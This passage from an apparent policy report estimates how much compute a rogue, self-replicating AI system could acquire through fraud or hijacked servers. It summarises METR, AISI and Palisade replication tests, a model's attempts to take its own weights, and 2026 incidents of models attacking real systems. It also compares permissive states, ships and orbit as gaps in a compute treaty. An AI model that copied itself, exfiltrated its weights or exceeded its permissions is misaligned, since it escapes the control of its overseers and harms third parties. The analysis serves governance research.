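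| FLOP in 100 days | 3.5×10^25 to 3.5×10^26 | 3×10^26 to 9×10^26 | 6×10^24 to 3.5×10^26 | 3.5×10^24 to 8×10^25 |

All four clusters could pass 10^24 FLOP, but none would reach 10^27 FLOP within 100 days. The Gulf cluster could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months, and the largest secret Chinese cluster could in about ten.

A great power that trained openly could train at a much larger scale. Colossus 2 alone could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. China could probably reach about 10^27 FLOP if it linked its three largest known sites, and more if it moved chips from smaller sites into a single cluster.

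## AI systems that acquire computing power for themselves

An AI system that was good at fraud could probably pay for several thousand chips without any person directing it. It could run many copies of itself on them, or train a model above the strictest limit in the treaty drafts. But it could afford only about a twentieth of the compute needed for a frontier training run. All reported cases of AI models copying themselves have occurred in tests that people set up.

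### Copies and successors

The scenario begins when a model runs on hardware that its developer doesn't control. Someone may have stolen the weights, the developer may have published them, or the model may have copied itself out. The model then earns or steals money to rent chips, or it breaks into other people's servers. It starts more copies of itself, which do the same. Eventually the copies might train a more capable successor.

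Running copies takes far less compute than training a successor, so an AI system could acquire enough chips to run copies of itself without getting near the number needed to train a successor. One copy of a mid-sized model needs one or two data center chips, and the copies can be in different countries because they exchange little data. Training a successor from scratch takes hundreds of chips even at the strictest treaty limit.

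Continuing to train the existing model takes less compute than training a new one. The MIRI draft would ban such training above 10^23 FLOP, which 29 H100s could perform in 100 days.

The idea dates to July 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed measuring "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists using money to get more computing power among the abilities in METR's definition, and notes that METR did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights.

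### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, the first full statement of a scenario in which AI agents that no human controls acquire resources, multiply and evade attempts to shut them down.

METR considered whether AI agents could raise the money through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send a payment. It estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. American victims reported losing about $2.8 billion to this fraud in 2024, according to the FBI, and 5% of that is $140 million. Adding foreign victims and unreported losses could bring that share into METR's range. But the 5% is an assumption. The agents would have to compete with experienced criminals, and banks would respond to a surge in fraud.

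METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, but several moderate obstacles together could still make success unlikely.

METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others, with good reason. A model inside an AI company already works with far more chips than it could rent with stolen money, so it might do more harm by staying there. People who misuse the same model also have an advantage over a model acting alone, because they have bank accounts and can sign for deliveries.

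Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI still studies the ability but no longer makes releases depend on it.

### What tests have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 20 tests, called RepliBench, that measure the skills an AI system needs to replicate itself. One test requires a model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI does not seem to have published comparable scores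 for 2026.

The 2025 models were best at the early steps, getting money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. A real attempt would also have to succeed at every step. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI thought the 2025 models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

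Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the later steps as one sequence. They told a model to break into a server with a known type of security flaw, copy an AI model onto it and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered questions. Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

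Palisade's headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The table also shows the rates with refusals counted as failures.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
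| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |

For a stolen or open model the first column is probably the better guide, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

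The experiment was easier than reality in several ways. Palisade supplied the machines and told the model which one to attack. Each target had one simple flaw and no defenses. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, and they didn't test that. A skeptical security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* makes a similar point about the planted flaws, and knows of no one who has done this with a language model outside a test.

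Copies of AI systems may soon need much less hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights started an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the usual rate. They think the number of copies might double every few days.

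A network of TV boxes would be nearly useless for training a successor. Even if each had a thousandth of an H100's speed, a generous assumption, a million of them would match only 1,000 H100s, and slow home internet connections would leave most of that capacity idle.

### Models that acted without permission

These experiments test whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to, not whether it would try on its own. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt by December 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, and in 0.5% of trials without those documents.

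In several incidents in 2026, models went beyond their instructions on the real internet. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In a similar case at OpenAI, a model gained internet access by itself.

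AISI had its own incident in the same month, when it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, on the open internet and with some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project and pressured its maintainer. A follow-up by AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

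In all these cases, the models were working on a test that people had given them, so the incidents are fairly weak evidence that a model would set out to support itself. They are better evidence that a model might deceive strangers or break into computers while pursuing some other goal, and more computing power is useful for many goals.

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, which was possible because the agents were running on its own systems. Copies running on hundreds of rented or hijacked servers could not all be shut down from one place.

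### What $100 million a year would rent

Suppose the copies took in $100 million a year, somewhat less than 5% of the email fraud that Americans report. Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s in May 2026, or $2.50 to $4 each. That looks plausible beside other figures. An H100 costs about $60,000 to buy and run for five years, or $1.37 an hour, and Tencent's five-year lease from Oracle works out at $1.60 per chip. A rogue AI system probably couldn't sign a lease like Tencent's, so the retail price is the right one to use:

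$100 million ÷ ($2.50 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 4,600 H100s

$100 million ÷ ($4 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 2,900 H100s

The table does the same for other budgets. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 40 if it used one byte per weight. Each copy can work on many tasks at once. The last column assumes 40% utilization and that the whole budget goes to training, leaving nothing for running copies.

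| Spending in a year | H100s rented all year | Copies of Qwen3.5-122B | Copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 | Or training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 29–46 | 14–23 | 0 or 1 | 4–6×10^23 |
| $10 million | 290–460 | 140–230 | 7–11 | 4–6×10^24 |
| $100 million | 2,900–4,600 | 1,400–2,300 | 70–110 | 4–6×10^25 |
| $1.5 billion | 43,000–68,000 | 21,000–34,000 | 1,100–1,700 | 5–9×10^26 |

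Running a copy of Qwen3.5-122B costs $44,000 to $70,000 a year, about as much as an ordinary salary, so any copy that earns more than that can pay for another. Honest work might not earn enough, though, because AI companies sell the same kind of labor and pay less for their chips. This is one reason to expect the copies to commit fraud or theft.

Renting the computing power to train a successor at the strictest treaty limit, 10^24 FLOP, would cost an AI system $1.7 million to $2.8 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the low end of the current frontier, would cost $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion at 16-bit precision, or about half that at 8-bit. With $100 million a year to spend, the system would need 17 to 28 years to pay for the 16-bit run.

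The last row of the table is the amount North Korean hackers stole from Bybit. One theft of that size could pay for as much training as Grok 4 received. The difficulty would be finding someone to rent out that many chips, since finishing the run in 100 days would take at least 150,000 H100s.

An AI system could train a model more cheaply by waiting for better algorithms. At the recent pace of progress, in about three years $100 million would be enough to train a model as capable as today's frontier models, though the leading companies would have much stronger ones by then. The system would also need a good training recipe, money for experiments and somewhere to run 10,000 to 17,000 linked H100s for 100 days.

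### Whether anyone could shut it down

Skeptics argue that such a system would become easier to find as it grew, because every additional copy would mean more accounts, payments and network traffic. Governments could make cloud companies check who rents their chips, even if they can't prevent online fraud. The new US export rule already gives data centers a reason to find out whether a customer that wants more than 750 H100s is Chinese.

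Lawful developers also have far more chips. OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 370 to 600 times what $100 million a year would rent. A rogue system would face defenders with better models and many more copies of them.

People who worry more about the scenario accept much of this. They argue that some copies would survive, without claiming that rogue systems would get even a twentieth of the world's chips. Gaming chips and data center chips are scattered around the world, small rentals often involve few checks, and copies could operate in separate groups so that finding one group didn't expose the rest. Governments have rarely managed to eliminate an insurgency or a network of hackers completely, even with great effort. A few countries with looser rules would make rogue copies even harder to eliminate.

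At first, the copies could spread faster than companies notice them. Each of Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 security industry report that Air and colleagues cite. The copies would soon run out of vulnerable servers with suitable chips, so their number wouldn't double every hour for 10 days.

Both sides could easily be right, because they are talking about different amounts of compute. A few hundred copies on scattered machines might survive for years, but a rented cluster of 10,000 H100s is a large account with a known provider, which can end the contract in a day. If governments began to track new chips, rogue systems would gradually have fewer available to them, although small models are improving and might run well enough on old ones.

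The replication tests don't measure how much harm a few hundred surviving copies could do, which is the critical question. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals who use AI agents than about AI acting alone.

### Accomplices and willing states

Human helpers would remove many of the obstacles. A system with money could pay people to open accounts, sign leases or install servers, and some of them might not know who their employer was. But police can arrest helpers, and each helper knows the location of some part of the operation and could reveal it.

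If a helper knew the truth and took charge, this would become a crime committed by a human using AI as a tool. Air and colleagues think a human-led operation faces fewer barriers, because the person can download a model and choose the hardware, whereas a rogue frontier model would first have to copy its own weights out and then find enough chips to run on.

An AI system backed by a willing state could use a large cluster without hiding from the local police. The state's chip supply would then limit how much computing power the system could get. The state could also switch the system off, at least until it came to depend on the system. To an outside government, this would look much like any other case of a state hosting forbidden training.

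### How much it could reach

The table gives rough ranges for a system without a knowing human partner, at 2026 prices, which are guesses based on the budgets above. The upper figure for training assumes that the system spends all $100 million on a single 100-day run and that the provider asks no questions. A provider that did ask would probably keep the run far smaller.

| | Running copies | Training a successor |
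|---|---|---|
| Chips | Small rentals or hijacked servers | One rented cluster, or several |
| Electricity | Supplied by the server's owner | Supplied by the data center |
| Main jurisdiction | Many host states | Usually one host state |
| Staff | None | The provider's technicians |
| Money | Fraud, theft or paid work | The same, saved up |
| Secrecy | Fairly easy at small scale | Training hidden at best, rental visible |
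| Protection from an order to stop | Many separate copies | None once the provider knows |
| H100-equivalents | 100–5,000 | 16–17,000 |
| FLOP in 100 days | Not applicable | 6×10^22 to 6×10^25 |

An AI system could use low-communication training to combine some of its smaller compute rentals into one training run. But spreading the chips out wastes compute, and every group of chips would have to stay hidden until the run ended.

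If rents fall as fast as AI chips improve, the same money will buy about five times as much compute by the end of 2030. The upper figure for a successor would then be about 3×10^26 FLOP, still less than one-fiftieth of the lowest estimate for a frontier run at that time.

An AI system without human partners could not operate its own computers on the high seas or in orbit, because people have to supply and repair ships and build and launch satellites. It could perhaps rent computing time on a ship or satellite that a company already operates, but the company could cut it off like any other customer.

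## Permissive states compared with places under no state

Permissive states are a larger gap in AI regulation today than places under no state, and will probably remain so until at least 2030. A government that wants to host a forbidden training run can give the developer electricity, technicians, a legal home and sometimes protection from attack. Places under no state offer little of this, and a ship or satellite there still needs some state for its flag, launch or ground links. Orbit could become a comparable gap in the 2030s, though mainly for the United States and China.

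### Land, sea and orbit side by side

The power and training compute rows are for about 2030 and assume that suppliers keep selling chips. In both rows, the land column is based on a new 1 GW site.

| | Land in a permissive state | The high seas | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Imports, the customer's stock or smuggling | The same, loaded in some port | The same, delivered to a launch site |
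| Power | 1 GW | 1–50 MW | 1–500 MW |
| Repair staff | Technicians on site | A small crew, or nobody | Nobody; about 9% of chips lost a year |
| Speed of building | About 22 months in the Emirates | No large AI ship announced | About 4 GW in 2031 in Forethought's slow case |
| Concealment | Plausible up to about 10 MW | Ship visible, its use hidden | Satellites visible, their use hidden |
| Legal cover | The host's own law | The flag state's law | The law of the state of registry |
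| Protection from force | From almost none to nuclear weapons | Whatever the flag state offers | The number of satellites, and fear of debris |
| Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | 4×10^27 to 1.7×10^28 | 9×10^24 to 9×10^26 | 5×10^24 to 1.4×10^27 |

Access to chips doesn't clearly favor a host state, an operator at sea or an operator in orbit. A chip embargo would remove most of a host state's advantage in scale. A state with only the 253,000 H100-equivalents in Stargate UAE's first phase could do about 9×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The same embargo would stop an operator at sea or in orbit, because it has to get the chips in some country before moving them.

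Supporters of orbital data centers usually compare their speed of construction with that of data centers in the United States. Forethought reports that the wait for a grid connection reaches five years in many US regions, and cites an industry tracker's estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. An operator in orbit avoids both problems, but so does a developer in a permissive state whose government moves the project to the front of the grid queue and overrules local opposition.

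A host state can also help hide a cluster in ways that a shipowner can't. It could put the cluster inside a military base, where Scher and Thiergart think inspections may be much harder because visitors might learn military secrets, so they suggest keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. A host could also hide chips in a secret room of a declared data center, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors check for such rooms. However, restrictions on access attract suspicion, a point that *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* makes about exclusion zones around seabed sites.

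Permissive states differ most in how well they can protect a developer from force. A small state without a serious army may be no safer for a developer than a ship. The permissive-state gap is large because a few states have both plenty of electricity and either nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

### What happened to HavenCo

In 2000, the company HavenCo began selling computing services on Sealand, a British anti-aircraft fort from the Second World War about seven miles off the English coast. Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) is the fullest scholarly account of the venture.

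Roy Bates, who had run a pirate radio station, occupied the fort and declared it the independent Principality of Sealand in 1967. A year later, an English court rejected firearms charges against Bates and his son, who had fired across the bow of a passing ship. The judge held that Parliament had not extended the firearms law beyond territorial waters. Sealand survived because officials then decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and that evicting him wasn't worth the use of force. Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles in 1987 and has since regarded the fort as lying in British waters.

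HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to free customers from national laws on speech and data. They expected revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year, but they got only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. One or two employees lived on the fort, and hosting there cost about ten times as much as on land. The cable to England was late, and then the company that provided service over it went bankrupt, so HavenCo had to rely on a satellite link of 128 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 ashore would take about 16 months.

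Few customers needed what HavenCo was selling. A company that does business in a country usually has staff, offices and bank accounts there, and a court can order it to produce its data wherever the servers are. Gambling companies that approached HavenCo had to incorporate in a real state to take payments, and they usually then rented servers there too. Criminals could hijack other people's computers for free. The only client HavenCo ever publicly confirmed, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

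Sealand's ruling family was also less permissive than the founders had hoped. In 2002, it rejected a plan to stream films from the fort because it feared the United States would urge Britain to pressure Sealand. That November, it took over HavenCo. Lackey said the family broke the settlement within days and owed him $220,000, which Bates's son Michael disputes. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

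HavenCo was badly organized and launched just as the dot-com boom was ending, so its failure alone doesn't prove that stateless computing can't work. Its dependence on states is more informative. The founders incorporated HavenCo in Anguilla and later in Cyprus, and their fallback plan was to accept British law. When fire broke out on the fort in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only guard.

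Others who tried to build their own islands did worse. In the 1960s, courts in the United States and Italy upheld their governments' right to stop private platforms off Florida and Rimini.

### Industries that small states license

Small states could defend gambling companies in international trade disputes, which Sealand couldn't do because no forum like the World Trade Organization (WTO) would have heard it. Antigua and Barbuda licensed online casinos and complained to the WTO that the United States discriminated against its gambling services. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the complaint in part, but the ruling did not open the American market to Antigua's casinos, and in 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by only $21 million a year.

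Offshore finance is far larger. The economist Gabriel Zucman has estimated that about 8% of the world's household financial wealth is in tax havens. But offshore finance works much less well for people whom a strict state's courts can still reach. In 1999, an American appeals court upheld a contempt finding against the operators of a Ponzi scheme who said they had lost control of their money in an offshore trust. Grimmelmann remarks that offshore banking protects people only as long as they are willing to sit in prison. An AI developer who lived in California and trained a forbidden model in another country would also be within reach of American courts.

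The biggest industry of this kind is ship registration. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from the UN's trade agency, puts the world fleet's capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons. On January 1, 2026, Liberia had 447 million tons registered, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45% of the total. Companies in Asia and Europe own 90% of the world's capacity. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from a shipping research institute, puts the ten largest open registries' share of the global merchant fleet at 55%.

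The large registries got this business while largely following the rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one possible weakness. A registry like Liberia's would risk a great deal of lawful business by sheltering a forbidden training run.

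### How AI training differs from these industries

Far fewer states could host a frontier training run than could register foreign ships. A state can register a ship that never visits its ports, and a gambling site needs only a few servers, but a 10^27 FLOP run takes about 230 MW with newer chips. Many small states don't have that much electricity to spare.

Shipping, like AI training, depends on very few suppliers. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the tonnage completed in 2025, according to UNCTAD, about the same as TSMC's share of advanced AI chips. Open registries still flourish because those three governments let their yards build for owners who use foreign flags, including many of their own citizens. Governments can use a concentrated supply chain to control an industry only if they choose to, as the United States already does with chips.

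Customers matter less for AI training than for gambling. An online casino needs players from the first day, so governments can hurt it by telling banks to block payments. A developer with enough money to finish a training run doesn't need customers during the run and may not need them afterwards.

Finally, ship registries serve tens of thousands of vessels, while only a handful of companies can train frontier AI. A state that hosted frontier training would depend on one or two of these companies, and other governments would know whom to pressure. These differences make permissive states a smaller gap in regulation for frontier AI than for shipping or finance. They matter much less for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which almost any state could power.

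### Why orbit could become the larger gap

Orbit may deserve more concern partly because computing capacity there could grow. Forethought doubts that orbital data centers will matter much before 2030, but finds it credible that most new computing capacity in the 2030s could go into space. Training in orbit has already begun at a tiny scale. LaRivee and Petit report that the startup Starcloud trained a language model there in late 2025.

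Most plans for enforcing a treaty assume that somebody can visit the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven use on-site inspectors and six include inspections at short notice. If monitoring fails, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut power to the whole facility from a single point, which nobody can do by hand to a satellite. An orbital site also has no local staff who might report a violation, though the engineers who built it and the operators on the ground still could.

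A treaty might also leave out orbit by accident. If it required each member to register and inspect the data centers on its territory, it would not cover satellites. Drafters could fix this in a sentence by covering any place under a member's "jurisdiction or control", as the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests does. That treaty's ban includes outer space and the high seas.

The lack of inspections in orbit matters less because inspectors could examine the chips before launch. Nobody could easily add more chips afterwards, whereas the owner of a building can bring in new servers as soon as the inspectors leave. Three of the eight proposals also include chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their license. Once a satellite was in orbit, its owner couldn't physically tamper with this lock, although a software attack might still work. Anyone with a telescope can also see a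 large fleet of satellites, and its operator can't hide it underground.

All of this depends on the cooperation of the government that controls the launch. For a frontier-scale cluster, that will probably be the United States or China, and no other government could force either of them to comply. If either wanted to breach a treaty by training in orbit, the main problem would be its refusal to comply, since it could also train on land.

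Ground links are a less reliable point of control than the launch. A single attack on a ground system in 2022 disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network in Europe. In 2026, Iranian jamming raised data losses on Starlink above 80% before SpaceX reduced them to about 10% in some areas. Such an attack could ruin a service with users on the ground, but a training run could continue without a connection if the data was already on board. At one gigabit per second, downloading the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take an hour and a half.

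### When a permissive state lends its flag or registry

Suppose a small state registers a ship full of AI chips for a fee and promises not to interfere. This case belongs to the permissive-state gap, even though the chips are in a stateless location, because a government has jurisdiction over the ship and chooses not to use it. Other governments would put pressure on that government, as they would if it hosted the chips on land.

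Sanctions on oil show how such pressure works. According to WorldPorts, a maritime news site, the registers of Comoros and Gabon shrank after Western governments sanctioned the company in the Emirates that ran them, but ships could still register under other flags. Benin's register grew by nearly 50,000% in 2025, from a very small base, and Gambia's by 574%, partly because of tankers carrying sanctioned oil. The International Maritime Organization is preparing guidelines on registration, partly to address fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes them as non-mandatory.

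An AI ship could change flags in the same way, but it would be easier to spot. Sanctioned tankers are numerous and look like other tankers, while a ship with 50 MW of AI chips might be the only one of its kind. Its owner also couldn't replace it quickly.

A satellite operator would find it harder than a shipowner to register in a permissive state. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, only a launching state can register a space object. A permissive state could qualify by arranging the launch, but if the satellite launched on an American rocket, the United States would be a launching state too, and the two governments would have to agree on which would register it. The convention has no procedure for moving a satellite to the register of a state that had no part in the launch.

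Investment doesn't solve this problem either. LaRivee and Petit cite reports that Gulf investors bought more than a fifth of the shares sold in SpaceX's stock market listing, for $15 billion to $17 billion. Those shares carry few votes, so their owners couldn't make SpaceX register its satellites in the Gulf.

Registering an orbital data center in a permissive foreign state would give its operator more protection under a rule that Joseph Yaffe of Aetherflux proposes in Bloomberg Law. Data in orbit would be subject only to the law of the state of registry, and other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations that send or receive it. Operators would have to prove with cryptographic checks that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Yaffe is writing about banks and privacy, but if the same rule applied to AI training, a permissive state could shield a run until the finished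 model was sent to the ground. A treaty could prevent that by making the operator's home state responsible as well.

Registering a vessel under a state's flag gives the developer legal cover but little else. The state wouldn't supply a power plant or repair staff, and it probably wouldn't send its navy to protect the vessel. It would also risk sanctions in return for only a registration fee, whereas hosting the same chips on land could bring it investment and jobs.

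A ship used to train AI counts as stateless only if it flies a false flag or has none. Windward, a maritime analytics firm, found that 57% of sanctioned tankers were sailing under false flags or were untraceable in official databases, according to WorldPorts. This many ships can operate this way because navies rarely use their right to board them. A government worried enough about an AI ship could board it the same day.
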